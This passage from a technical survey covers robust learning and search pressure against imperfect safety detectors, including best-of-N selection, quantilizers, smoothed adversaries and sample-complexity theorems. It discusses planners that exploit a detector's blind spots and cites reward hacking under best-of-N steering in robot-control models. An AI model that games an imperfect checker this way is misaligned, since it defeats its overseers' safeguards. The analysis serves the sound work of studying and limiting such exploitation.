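Best-of-N selection, the usual name for generating N responses and keeping the highest-scoring one, fits this measure neatly. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact probability of each output. If no two outputs have the same score, selection returns y when all N draws score no higher than y but not all score lower, so

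Q(y) = F(y)^N − F₋(y)^N,

where F(y) is the chance that one draw scores no higher than y and F₋(y) the chance that it scores lower. The difference between F and F₋ is P(y), and it follows that Q(y) is at most N · P(y). In fact the same cap applies to any way of choosing among N independent draws, because the planner can't return y unless one of the draws was y. A search over 100,000 candidates is therefore worth at most log₂(100,000), or 16.6 bits. For ε = 10⁻⁴ and N = 1,000, the density-ratio bound gives a risk of 10%, close to the exact 9.5%.

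Researchers who work on language models usually measure search by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of Q/P over the planner's choices. Beirami and colleagues show that for best-of-N this divergence is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, which many papers had treated as its exact value. With two equally likely outputs, for instance, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, however large N is.

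A low KL divergence gives much less protection than a low density ratio, because KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio, and that average can be low even when the ratio is huge on a few inputs. Wachi and colleagues use the χ² divergence, which averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. If a planner's density ratio never exceeds 10, its χ² divergence is at most 9 and its KL divergence is at most 2.3, but other planners can meet those looser limits while taking far more risk.

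| Cap on the planner | Highest possible risk if ε is one in a million | Clean trials to certify a risk below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio at most 10 | 0.001% | 598 |
| χ² divergence at most 9 | 0.3% | 10,900 |
| KL divergence at most 2.3 | 20% | 1.6 × 10²² |

### Planners that limit their own search

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) describes Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, a planner that caps the density ratio by design. The quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top share q of a reference distribution, such as the actions a human might take. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference distribution, so the expected value of any nonnegative cost also grows by at most a factor of 1/q. That factor is 10 when q = 0.1 and 100 when q = 0.01. Taylor proved that no other planner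 with the same cap on costs achieves a higher expected utility.

Suppose the pump's controller picks at random from the hottest 1% of accepted settings, instead of always taking the hottest, and the reference distribution is uniform. The detector accepts about 22 degrees in total, so the hottest 1% consists of the sliver and the range from 62.78 to 63. The controller picks a setting in the sliver about once in 2,200 choices. The rest of the time, it runs the pump within a quarter of a degree of the hottest normal setting.

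A quantilizer can also draw many candidates without increasing search pressure. If it draws 100,000 and picks at random from the best 1,000, the density ratio is still at most 100. About 6,000 clean trials are enough to certify a risk below 5%, compared with 5.8 million if it takes the best candidate.

The guarantee depends heavily on the reference distribution. If ordinary actions are dangerous, a hundred times their expected harm may be unacceptable. MIRI also notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. A planner that doubles the probability of its preferred option in each of 20 decisions can make one sequence of decisions about a million times as likely. That factor applies in full when the harm comes from the combination of decisions, but the risks only add up when each harm comes from a single decision.

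Limiting search also gives up some of its benefits. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested a softer form of selection on models that control robots. As N grew, taking the top score increasingly favoured actions whose scores were too high. Without any selection, the models safely completed 43.8% of tasks. Moderately soft selection raised this by 8 to 9 percentage points, but very soft selection lost most of that gain. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) gives some theoretical support for limiting search. It proves that best-of-N performs worse when N is large and the reward model is imperfect, and presents a method based on rejection sampling whose performance doesn't decline as N grows.

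Limiting the density ratio does not correct the detector's errors, however strict the limit. Wachi and colleagues distinguish contamination, the share of accepted outputs that are unsafe, from amplification, the extra weight that selection gives to those unsafe outputs. Even with no amplification, the planner returns unsafe outputs at the same rate as they occur among accepted draws.

### An adversary that returns every round

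Research on online learning puts the same cap on an adversary that acts repeatedly. In *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021) let the adversary choose a new distribution each round after seeing the learner's earlier rules and all earlier inputs. The distribution's density can be at most 1/σ times that of a uniform distribution, so 1/σ corresponds to 2^b. The learner sees the correct label after each input.

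Their main tool converts a density ratio into a number of candidates. Suppose the adversary wants a random input from a set S that covers a share σ of the space. It can draw k uniform candidates and pick at random among those that fall in S. This fails only if all k miss S, which has probability (1 − σ)^k, and every distribution the cap allows is a mixture of such cases. Over t rounds, the adversary's inputs all lie among kt uniform draws with probability at least 1 − t(1 − σ)^k. With σ = 0.01 and a single round, 459 candidates are enough for 99% probability. A planner with a density ratio of 100 therefore has little more power than one that picks from a few hundred random candidates.

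The cap makes an otherwise impossible learning problem feasible. Suppose the pump is safe below some unknown temperature. An unrestricted adversary can always choose a reading between the highest one known to be safe and the lowest known to be unsafe, then give it whichever label the learner did not predict. It can do this forever, since there is always another number in the gap. An adversary with a capped density can't aim at the gap once it is small. Haghtalab and colleagues show that over T rounds, a learner using a class of VC dimension d then makes at most about

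√(T · d · ln(T/(dσ))) + d · ln(T/(dσ))

more mistakes than the best rule in the class, leaving out constants and smaller factors.

This bound depends on the density ratio only through a logarithm. With a million rounds and d = 2, raising the ratio from 1 to a million increases the bound by less than half. The increase is much smaller than 2^b because the learner receives correct labels for the inputs the adversary chose, and because the bound counts total mistakes. The higher bound still allows thousands of extra mistakes over the million rounds. A spam filter may be able to tolerate them, but the first serious mistake could destroy the pump.

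Haghtalab and colleagues assume that the learner knows the uniform distribution used in the cap. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (2025) reports that later work recovered essentially the same results with an unknown base distribution. However, Liu and Roy (2026) prove in *Sequential Probability Assignment against Smoothed Adversaries with Unknown Base Measure* that an unknown base distribution makes learning harder for some classes when the learner must give probabilities and is penalized heavily for confident mistakes.

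### Unlimited search

A planner that improves its candidates step by step, as Gilmer and colleagues' search on the spheres did, can reach inputs that independent draws would almost never produce. We can infer little about such a planner's density ratio from the number of candidates it examines, which is why Wachi and colleagues exclude tree search and similar methods from their bounds. If b has no cap, the bound 2^b · ε is useless for any ε above zero, so the boundary of the accepted region has to be right everywhere.

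Statisticians measure that kind of accuracy with the Hausdorff distance between two sets A and B, which is the farthest that any point of either set lies from the other set:

d_H(A, B) = max{ sup_{a∈A} dist(a, B), sup_{b∈B} dist(b, A) }.

For the pump, let A be the true normal range, 41 to 63 degrees, and let B be the detector's accepted region, which also includes the sliver at 90 degrees. A and B differ by only one ten-thousandth of a degree in total length, but their Hausdorff distance is 27 degrees.

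*Adaptive Hausdorff Estimation of Density Level Sets* (Singh, Scott and Nowak, 2009) derives how quickly this distance can shrink as data accumulate. It defines the normal region as a level set, the set of inputs where the probability density is at least some level γ. The edge of this region is harder to locate when the density is flatter near it, and a number α limits how flat the density can be. At a small distance r from the edge, the density must differ from γ by at least a constant times r^α. With α = 1, the difference grows at least in proportion to r, while a larger α allows a flatter density.

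Their estimator is a histogram. It divides the space into cubes of side s and accepts every cube whose estimated density is at least γ. A cube holds about n·s^d of the n examples, where d is the number of features, so the error in its estimated density is about √(log n / (n·s^d)). The log n is the cost of being right about all the cubes at once. The estimator can misjudge a cube only if its true density is within that error of γ, which places it within about the error to the power 1/α of the edge. The cubes themselves add an error of about s. Smaller cubes reduce this second error but hold fewer examples, and the two errors balance when

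s^α = √(log n / (n·s^d)), which gives s = (n/log n)^(−1/(d+2α)).

The Hausdorff distance shrinks at the same rate. This rate is minimax, so no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor in the worst case over this class of densities. Singh and colleagues also give a way to choose the cube size without knowing α that comes very close to this rate.

With α = 1, halving the error multiplies n/log n by 8 if there is one feature and by 2^12, or 4,096, if there are ten (d = 10). Each additional feature doubles the multiplier. Starting from a million examples with ten features, the engineer would need about 6.7 billion examples rather than 4.1 billion, because log n grows too.

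The requirement is slightly lower if the engineer wants to accept the whole support, which is everywhere the density is above zero. The exponent is then −1/(d+α), so halving the error with d = 10 and α = 1 takes 2,048 times as much data. Both results assume that the normal region has no arbitrarily thin ribbons or tiny isolated islands, because no finite sample can reveal them.

For smooth regions, the data needed for accuracy everywhere grows at the same rate as the data needed for accuracy on average. Rodríguez-Casal and Saavedra-Nieves (2019), in *Minimax Hausdorff estimation of density level sets*, study level sets for which every outside point lies in a ball of some fixed radius that misses the set. Their estimator keeps the examples whose estimated density is well above γ and encloses them in a surface made of arcs of balls. They prove the same rate for the Hausdorff distance and for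 the total volume of the region where the estimate and the true set disagree. In most cases where the best possible rates are known, the estimator achieves them for both measures, up to logarithmic factors. With ten features and a density that has one continuous derivative, halving either error takes about 4,096 times as many examples. With two derivatives, it takes about 128 times as many.

The rates agree because the error for such a set is spread along its whole boundary. If an estimate is off by a distance h almost everywhere along the edge, its volume error is proportional to h, so halving one error halves the other. The amount of data needed depends mostly on the number of features and how freely the boundary's shape can vary. If the normal region is known to be a box with sides parallel to the axes, and the data are spread evenly inside it, the gaps between the tightest box around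 the data and the true edges shrink in proportion to 1/n, so halving the error takes only twice as many examples. The tightest box also lies inside the true one, so there are no false acceptances for a planner to find.

### The strip that remains

For a general shape, a Hausdorff distance of h still allows the detector to accept a strip of width h outside the true region. A planner with unlimited search will go to the outer edge of the strip if its objective increases in that direction, but every input it can choose lies within h of a normal one. This may be enough for the pump. If h is half a degree, the hottest accepted setting is at most 63.5 degrees, and the bearings don't begin to fail until 68.

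The strip is harmless only if inputs near a normal input are safe, which depends on how the features measure distance. A lethal dose of botulinum toxin weighs far less than a grain of salt, so if the detector measures burritos by the weight of each ingredient, a poisoned burrito is almost indistinguishable from a normal one. The detector would reject it only if h were smaller than the lethal dose.

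The engineer could remove the strip by rejecting everything within h of the edge of the accepted region, but this would cause more false rejections. The right h is also hard to determine, because although the theorem gives the rate at which the error shrinks, its constants depend on properties of the density that the engineer doesn't know.

Trimming the edge also fails when the normal region contains a narrow unsafe gap. Suppose running the pump at any setting between 49.9 and 50.1 degrees damages it, and its operators have always avoided that range. A detector that accepts everything from 41 to 63 degrees then has a Hausdorff error of only 0.1 degrees, and trimming 0.1 degrees from each end does not make it reject the unsafe settings. A controller whose objective peaks at 50 degrees will run the pump there.

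## Why can robust generalization need more data than ordinary generalization?

Many planners start from an ordinary input and change it a little, rather than drawing candidates at random or searching the whole input space. For example, a controller might adjust the pump's current settings, or a spammer might reword a message. The perturbation budget is the limit on how far they can go, and the robust error is the share of inputs from which they can reach a mistake. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that enough data for a low ordinary error can be far too little for a low robust error, even in a very simple problem.

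### Two Gaussian classes

The main example has two classes, +1 and −1, and inputs with d coordinates. Inputs of class +1 scatter around an unknown centre θ, and inputs of class −1 scatter around −θ. θ has length √d, so its typical coordinate has size 1. The scatter is independent Gaussian noise in each coordinate, with a standard deviation σ of a small constant times d^(1/4). The learner gets labelled examples of both classes, but a novelty detector usually doesn't.

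For ordinary accuracy, a single labelled example (x, y) is enough. The learner estimates θ as w = y·x. To classify a new input, it multiplies each coordinate by the matching coordinate of w, adds the products, and answers +1 if the sum is positive. Each coordinate of w is mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels in the sum while the signal accumulates, so with high probability the rule's error is at most 1%.

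Now suppose an adversary can change every coordinate of the new input by up to ε. If the learner averages y·x over n examples, its robust error falls to 1% once n reaches a constant times ε²√d, for any ε up to 1/4. With fewer than a smaller constant times ε²√d/log d examples, any algorithm has an expected robust error of almost 50%, which is no better than guessing. For a fixed ε, the number of examples needed therefore grows roughly as √d, whereas ordinary learning needs only one example however large d is.

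### How small errors add up

Suppose d is 10,000, every coordinate of θ is 1, and σ is 5. Each coordinate of w is then 1 plus noise of about 5. On new inputs from class +1, the score averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the ordinary error is below 0.01%.

Changing each coordinate by 0.25 in a random direction moves the score by only about 127, because the effects mostly cancel. An adversary that knows w can choose each direction so that every change lowers the score. The total drop is ε times the sum of the absolute values of w's coordinates, which is 0.25 × 40,700, or about 10,200. This is enough to push about half the inputs into the wrong class, although each change is only a twentieth of the noise in that coordinate.

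Most of the 40,700 comes from errors in estimating θ. The absolute values of θ's coordinates add up to only 10,000, so a rule that used the true centre, θ, would lose 2,500 points from a score of about 10,000 and would almost never make a mistake. A robust rule therefore exists, but one example doesn't contain enough information to find it.

Averaging over n examples reduces the noise in each coordinate of w to σ/√n. The adversary can then lower the score by about 0.8·ε·σ/√n per coordinate, while the signal adds 1. The signal is larger when n is greater than about 0.64·ε²σ², a threshold that grows with √d for fixed ε because σ² is proportional to √d. With σ = d^(1/4)/2 and ε = 0.25, averaging needs 3 examples to bring the robust error below 1% when d is 10,000, 15 when d is a million, and about 120 when d is 100 million. One example keeps the ordinary error below 0.01% in all three cases.

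The gap is therefore modest unless the inputs have very many coordinates. The lower bound is even weaker, since with the same σ and ε it rules out learning from a single example only once d reaches about 90 million.

To prove the lower bound, Schmidt and colleagues draw θ at random from a standard Gaussian. After n examples, the best estimate of θ has coordinates of typical size √(n/(σ² + n)), because a learner with few noisy examples should shrink its estimate towards zero. If n is small enough, even the largest coordinate is below ε. The adversary can then subtract this estimate from every input of class +1 and add it to every input of class −1. Given only the training data, the two classes now have identical distributions, so no rule learned from that data can separate them.

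This adversary needs the training data but not the learned rule, and it applies the same shift to every input in a class. The bound therefore also covers an unplanned change in conditions that moves the class centres by up to ε per coordinate after training. But the proof assumes that all directions for θ are equally likely. As Schmidt and colleagues point out, an algorithm with reliable prior knowledge about θ could learn from fewer examples.

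### Inputs that can be rounded

In the second example, every coordinate is either +1 or −1, and it matches the corresponding coordinate of its class centre with probability 1/2 + τ, where τ is about d^(−1/4). One training example is again enough for an ordinary error of at most 1%.

Linear rules, which use a weighted sum of the coordinates, need at least about ε²d/log d examples to be robust. No amount of data makes them reliable once ε exceeds 3τ. For ε up to 3τ, this lower bound is at most on the order of √d, much as in the Gaussian case.

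The gap disappears if the learner adds a small nonlinear step, rounding each coordinate to the nearer of +1 and −1 before applying the rule. An adversary with ε below 1 can turn a 1 into 0.2, but rounding turns it back into 1. One example is then enough for a robust error of 1% at any ε below 1.

Rounding works because genuine inputs never fall between the two values. Gaussian inputs can take any value, so they have no such gap. Two problems that are equally easy in the passive setting can therefore need very different amounts of data for robustness, and the ordinary error rate does not reflect this difference.

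### Experiments on images

Schmidt and colleagues then trained neural networks on subsets of MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object) and SVHN (house numbers, with more than 600,000 training images). They used adversarial training, which repeatedly searches for the allowed change to a training image that most increases the network's loss, then trains the network on the altered image.

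On all three datasets, reaching a given robust accuracy took significantly more images than reaching the same ordinary accuracy. SVHN was the only dataset large enough to show both accuracies levelling off, and ordinary accuracy did so with far fewer images.

The problem was clearest on CIFAR-10. The network classified nearly all its training images correctly even under attack, but only 47% of attacked test images, which was the best published result at the time. Its accuracy on unaltered test images was about 87%. The network was flexible enough to fit a robust rule to the training set, but that rule generalized poorly to test images. On MNIST, robust accuracy was around 90%, with a fairly small gap between training and test images.

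Nearly all pixels in MNIST images are black or white, so the images resemble the ±1 example. When Schmidt and colleagues added a fixed thresholding layer to the network, it needed far fewer training images to become robust. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where pixels take many intermediate values.

Researchers have since tried both larger networks and more data. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust CIFAR-10 models from 2018 to 2024 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that allows each pixel value to change by up to 8/255 of its full range and records whether a model trained on extra data. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that larger networks and large sets of synthetic images improve robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but that scaling studies expect it to level off near 90%. Low-quality synthetic images limit the benefit.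 This progress fits the conjecture that the 50,000 original training images were too few, although some of it came from the larger networks.

Part of the remaining 10% comes from altered images that also fool people. If a change makes a photograph of a cat look like a dog to everyone, it is no longer obvious that a classifier should answer "cat".

### Two definitions of robust error

*Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) compares two definitions that treat such cases differently. Let c be the true rule, h the learned rule, x a random input, and B(x) the set of inputs within the perturbation budget of x.

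- Constant-in-the-ball error is the chance that some z in B(x) has h(z) ≠ c(x). The rule must give every nearby input the answer that was correct for x.
- Exact-in-the-ball error is the chance that some z in B(x) has h(z) ≠ c(z). The rule must give every nearby input its own correct answer.

Suppose the pump is healthy from 41 to 63 degrees and the budget is one degree. A perfect detector accepts a reading of 62.5 and rejects 63.5. The constant-in-the-ball definition counts this as an error because the verdict changed within the budget, but the exact-in-the-ball definition doesn't, because both verdicts are right.

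The second definition can also count an error that the first does not. In the earlier example, the detector accepts a narrow range of damaging settings around 50 degrees. A controller starting from 49.5 can reach any setting from 48.5 to 50.5, and the detector accepts them all. Its output doesn't change over that range, so 49.5 is not an error under the first definition, but it is under the second because the detector wrongly accepts 50.

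Exact-in-the-ball error is the better measure for a planner, because the harm depends on the input it ends up choosing, not where it started. If the budget grows to cover every input, zero error under this definition means the rule is right everywhere, which is the guarantee needed against unlimited search. Under the constant-in-the-ball definition, a budget that large leads to a rule that gives every input the same verdict. That definition suits attackers whose changes don't alter the correct verdict, such as adding faint noise to a photograph.

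Measuring exact-in-the-ball error requires the correct answers for inputs nobody has collected. Constant-in-the-ball error needs only the label of the original input, and most research on attacks uses it, including the work of Schmidt and colleagues. In their Gaussian example, the choice between the two matters little when ε is 0.25, because a rule based on the true centre would almost never change its answer under a perturbation within the budget.

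### When the adversary flips bits

Under the exact-in-the-ball definition, robust learning can require exponentially many examples. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) studies inputs of d bits and an adversary that can flip up to ρ of them. The true rule is a monotone conjunction, which answers "yes" when every bit in some fixed group is 1. This is one of the simplest kinds of rule, and ordinary learning needs a number of examples proportional to d.

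Any algorithm that learns these conjunctions robustly when all inputs are equally likely needs at least 2^(κρ) examples, for any κ below 2 and a large enough budget ρ. When κ is close to 2, each extra bit in the budget multiplies this lower bound by nearly four. The same bound applies to any class that includes these conjunctions, such as linear classifiers.

The proof uses two conjunctions of 2ρ bits each, with no bits in common. For example, suppose a pumping station has 100 switches and fails only when 20 particular switches are all on. The engineers know that these 20 are either group A or group B, which share no switches. Their records contain random settings, and each group is fully on in about one in a million of these. With 363,000 records, there is an even chance that neither group was ever fully on. In that case, every recorded setting was safe, and the engineers can't tell from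 the records which group causes the failure.

Suppose a controller starts from a random setting and can flip up to 10 switches. In about 59% of settings, at least 10 of group A's switches are already on, so the controller can turn on the rest. The resulting setting is a failure if group A causes failures, but it is almost always safe if group B does. The detector must give this setting a single label, which will be wrong in one of the two cases. Averaged over both cases, its robust error is therefore at least 25% when the records contain no failures. A detector that labels every setting safe still has an ordinary error of only one in a million.

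Ten flips apply a lot of search pressure as measured by density ratio, because they raise the chance of failure from one in a million to 59%, a factor of about 600,000, or 19 bits.

The engineers could avoid false acceptances by rejecting any setting in which either group is fully on. Here, that would needlessly reject very few settings, because only two groups could be the unsafe one. If any group of 20 switches could be unsafe, there are more than 10^20 possibilities. Almost every new setting turns on some group that the records have never shown to be safe, so the same rule would reject nearly all new settings.

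When the budget ρ is only about log₂ d, 4^ρ is about d². Gourdeau and colleagues prove that a polynomial number of examples is then enough for conjunctions and for decision lists, which apply a sequence of if-then tests on up to k bits each. The learner runs an ordinary algorithm with a much lower target for ordinary error. This works for conjunctions because errors that rare require many bits to take particular values at once, and a random input usually has too many of those bits wrong for about log₂ d flips to fix.

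A polynomial amount of data can still be impossibly large. The proved bound raises d to a power of order k·8^k·(1 + α)^(2k²), where α is the largest factor by which flipping one bit can change an input's probability. For tests on two bits (k = 2) and equally likely inputs (α = 1), this comes to about 33,000. Gourdeau and colleagues ask whether a learner designed for robustness could do much better.

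These positive results also require α to be finite, so that no input has zero probability. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of what happens otherwise. Suppose a machine has a main sensor and a backup that always agree in the records, and the correct answer depends on only one of them. An adversary who can change one sensor can make them disagree, and no number of records will show which one determines the answer. Any learner therefore has a robust error of at least 50% for one of the two possibilities. If the data can come from any distribution, no nontrivial class can be learned efficiently and robustly, even when the adversary can change only one bit.

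That result applies to exact-in-the-ball error, but guarantees for arbitrary distributions exist under the constant-in-the-ball definition. Work from 2026 is relevant to how much data robustness requires without assumptions about the distribution.

Gourdeau suggests that it may be unfair to test a learner on inputs where duplicated features disagree, since such inputs may be meaningless. This objection is reasonable when the features could never disagree, but it is less convincing when a planner can tamper with one sensor, because tampering makes them disagree.

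The right kind of expert help can reduce the amount of data needed. For conjunctions on equally likely inputs, the exponential requirement remains even if the learner can ask for the correct labels of inputs near its training examples. Gourdeau also considers an oracle that checks the learned rule against the truth throughout a region around a training example and returns a mistake if there is one. This oracle makes robust learning possible for many classes under any distribution if the region is as large as the adversary's budget. With a smaller region, robust learning without assumptions about the distribution is impossible for a wide variety of classes. Similarly, the judge that Christiano proposed for burritos would have to search at least as far from familiar burritos as the planner does.

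### Unlabelled data

The requirement of √d examples in the Gaussian problem applies to labelled examples. In Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, the starting point is that an altered input can get the wrong label in only two ways. Either the rule was already wrong about the original, or the alteration changed its verdict. So

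robust error ≤ ordinary error + instability,

where instability is the chance that some allowed change alters the rule's verdict on a random input. A learner can estimate and reduce instability without knowing any labels.

For the two Gaussian classes, Zhai and colleagues first find the direction in which the unlabelled inputs are most spread out, which is close to the line through θ and −θ. They then use a single labelled example to tell which end belongs to class +1. With one label and a number of unlabelled inputs proportional to d, the robust error is at most 1% for any ε up to 1/2.

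This saves labels, but it doesn't reduce the total amount of data. The proof uses on the order of d unlabelled inputs in place of √d labelled ones. For a million coordinates, that means millions of inputs instead of perhaps a few dozen. This is worthwhile when inputs are cheap to collect and experts are expensive.

On photographs, unlabelled data made up for some of the missing labels. Zhai and colleagues kept the labels of 10,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Training on those alone gave a robust accuracy of 37.5%. Adding the other 40,000 images without labels raised it to 42.5%, compared with 50.0% when all the images had labels. The unlabelled images therefore recovered 40% of the difference, but only about 15% when 5,000 images had labels. Zhai and colleagues also report that another group improved on the best robust accuracy of the time by adding unlabelled images from outside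 CIFAR-10.

Reducing instability helps when the correct answer stays the same throughout the budget. It can't teach a detector that 50 degrees is unsafe when 49.5 is fine, and a penalty on instability would push the detector towards accepting both. In the switch example, unlabelled settings wouldn't help, because the engineers already know that all settings are equally likely but don't know which ones cause a failure.

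### When more data makes things worse

Adversarial training can also make a model perform worse on ordinary inputs as its training set grows. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) and *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) prove this for Gaussian classes and linear rules with a limit on the size of each weight. Both papers use a linear loss, which rewards both correct answers and high scores for the correct class.

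Suppose a single feature averages 1 in class +1 and −1 in class −1, with a standard deviation of 2, and an adversary can move it by 1.5. Robust training depends on the average of the feature times the label over the training examples. It gives the feature its full positive weight if this average is above 1.5, its full negative weight if it is below −1.5, and no weight in between. With four examples, noise lifts the average above 1.5 about 31% of the time, and the classifier then uses the feature, which helps on ordinary inputs. With 100 examples, the average is close to 1 and exceeds 1.5 less than 1% of the time, so the classifier almost always ignores the feature and loses that help.

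The effect of more data depends on whether the adversary's budget is larger or smaller than the signal, which is 1 in this example. If the budget is larger, the gap in ordinary loss between the robust model and a standard one grows toward a limit as data is added. If the budget is smaller, the gap grows at first and eventually shrinks to zero, but Chen and colleagues show that the growing phase can be arbitrarily long when the budget is close to the signal. Min and colleagues found that the robust model's own loss falls steadily with more data against a weak adversary, but can fall, rise and then fall again against one slightly weaker than the signal. They saw similar effects in experiments with support vector machines and linear regression.

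Both papers measure performance on unaltered inputs, so they don't contradict the finding that robustness needs more data. In the one-feature example, ignoring the feature is the right response to an adversary that can move it by 1.5, because that shift can make a typical member of one class look like the other. The loss is avoidable only if the engineer has overestimated what a planner can change. In that case, more examples make the detector more likely to discard information it could safely have used.

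## Does robustness always cost more data?

The Gaussian and switch examples each compare ordinary and robust learning on one distribution of inputs. Learning theorists more often ask how many examples are enough for any distribution. Two papers from 2026 prove that, by this standard, robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning. Both use constant-in-the-ball error, which treats the original input's label as correct for the altered input, and this limits how far their results apply to novelty detectors.

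### Rules outside the class

In ordinary learning, it is enough to pick the rule in the class that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. The natural robust version counts a training example as a mistake if any allowed change to it leads to the wrong verdict, then picks the rule with the fewest such mistakes. Adversarial training approximates this in practice. But Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, proved that there is a class of VC dimension 1 for which this robust method and every other proper learner (one that always outputs a rule from the class) can fail, however many examples they have.

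In this construction, no two rules share a flaw. Suppose a machine has 300 known kinds of harmful setting. Every candidate detector rejects all 300, but for 100 of them it accepts some slightly altered version. There is one candidate for each choice of 100 kinds, and no two candidates accept the same altered setting. Only 200 of the kinds occur in practice, so the candidate whose flaws all lie near the other 100 is perfectly robust.

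A learner that sees 100 examples can discard the candidates with flaws near them. It can't tell which of the remaining kinds never occur, so the candidate it chooses will probably have some flaws near kinds that do. If the 200 kinds are a random selection, the expected robust error is at least 25%. Larger families of this sort cause the same problem for larger samples, and Montasser and colleagues combine families of every size into one class that no proper learner can learn.

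An improper learner, which may output a rule from outside the class, can take a majority vote of three candidates. At most one of the three wrongly accepts any given setting, so the vote is always right, even if each candidate is badly flawed.

Montasser and colleagues proved that an improper learner can robustly learn any class of finite VC dimension, whatever the kind of perturbation. If d is the VC dimension and some rule in the class is perfectly robust, at most about d·d*/ε examples are needed to reach a robust error of ε, ignoring logarithms. Here d* is the dual VC dimension, the largest number of rules for which every combination of verdicts occurs at some input. For linear rules, d* is proportional to d, but for some classes it is as large as 2^(d+1) − 1. With d = 10, that is 2,047, so the bound could be about two thousand times the number needed without robustness.

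### Tolerance

In *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (February 2025), Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner still described the best general learners as needing a number of examples exponential in the VC dimension. They studied an easier goal, in which the learner must withstand changes of up to some distance r, but its robust error only has to match the error of the best rule in the class against slightly larger changes, up to (1 + γ)r.

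When some rule in the class makes no errors under the larger changes, the learner first fits a rule that is robust to those changes on the training data. It then replaces the rule's label for each input with the majority label in a small ball around that input. This smoothing removes thin regions of error. For instance, if the ball extends a twentieth of a degree either way, smoothing removes the sliver around 90 degrees that the pump detector wrongly accepts, because the detector rejects nearly every setting close to it.

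The number of examples needed is proportional to the VC dimension and also grows with the number of features and with log(1/γ). Ashtiani and colleagues prove that proper learners, which must choose a predictor from the class, can fail even with tolerance, again for a class of VC dimension 1.

### Bagging

Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, removed the exponential factor without any tolerance. The method is bagging, a technique from the 1990s that trains many rules on random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote. Given n examples, the learner repeats three steps:

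1. Pick a random length t between n/4 and n − 1.
2. Draw t examples, with replacement, from the first t in the training set.
3. Fit a robust rule to them.

The number of repetitions is proportional to d* + ln(1/δ). If some rule in the class is perfectly robust, then with probability 1 − δ the vote's robust error is at most a constant times (d + ln(1/δ))/n.

Voting works because it changes the order in which things happen. Write f_S for the rule fitted to a random sample S, and compare two quantities for a random input x with label y:

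- the chance, over S, that some allowed change to x fools f_S;
- the highest chance, over S, that any single allowed change to x fools f_S.

If the adversary picks the change after seeing the fitted rule, the average error over altered inputs may never approach zero, as the class of privately flawed detectors shows. If the adversary must commit to one change before the learner draws its sample, the average error falls roughly as d/n. An adversary facing a vote is similarly constrained, since it needs one altered input that fools at least half of the rules.

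### The September result

A month later, *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) gave a short proof for a slightly different vote. The learner fits a robust rule to each of the 2^m subsets of the m training examples, then takes the majority vote of those rules.

They also cover the agnostic setting, where no rule in the class may be perfectly robust. There the learner averages votes from training sets of different lengths, and uses held-out examples to choose how large a share of votes an input needs. If R* is the lowest robust error in the class, the learner's robust error is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

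R* + C·(√(R*·(d + ln(1/δ))/m) + (d + ln(1/δ))/m)

for some constant C. Coming within ε of R* therefore takes on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε examples if R* is zero, and (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² in general. These are the rates for ordinary learning. No learner can do better in the worst case by more than a constant factor, because a perturbation budget of zero turns robust learning into ordinary learning. Montasser's agnostic bound is slightly weaker, with extra logarithmic factors.

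The proof for R* = 0 is mostly counting. We test each of the m examples against the vote trained on the other m − 1. Suppose the adversary can fool q of these votes, and for each one let z_i be an altered input that fools it.

1. If the vote without example i is wrong at z_i, at least half of the subsets that omit i give rules that are wrong there. That is at least a quarter of all subsets. The rule from a random subset is therefore wrong at q/4 or more of the z_i on average, which is possible only if at least one subset in 16 gives a rule that is wrong at q/5 or more.
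2. On q inputs, a class of VC dimension d can produce at most (eq/d)^d patterns of right and wrong verdicts. Some pattern with q/5 or more errors must therefore come from at least a share 1/(16·(eq/d)^d) of all subsets.
3. Each fitted rule is right about every allowed change to the examples in its own subset. A subset whose rule is wrong at z_i must therefore omit example i. All the subsets behind that pattern omit the same q/5 or more examples, and at most a share 2^(−q/5) of subsets can do that.

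Together, these steps require 2^(q/5) ≤ 16·(eq/d)^d, which is false once q reaches 60d. The adversary can therefore fool at most 60d of the m votes. A new input is statistically no different from a left-out example, so a vote trained on m − 1 random examples has an expected robust error of at most 60d/m. For intervals, d = 2, so the bound is 5% at 2,400 examples.

This argument uses only one altered input per example, so it holds for a perturbation budget of any size, whether the adversary can choose from ten changes or infinitely many.

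Robustness can still require more computation. A learner can approximate the vote over all subsets by sampling some at random, but the number of subsets it needs depends on d*. Montasser proves that, for some classes, a learner that makes fewer than d* robust fits has at least a one-in-three chance of a robust error above 20%, however much data it has. With d = 10, a robust learner may need 2,047 fits, whereas three are enough for ordinary learning.

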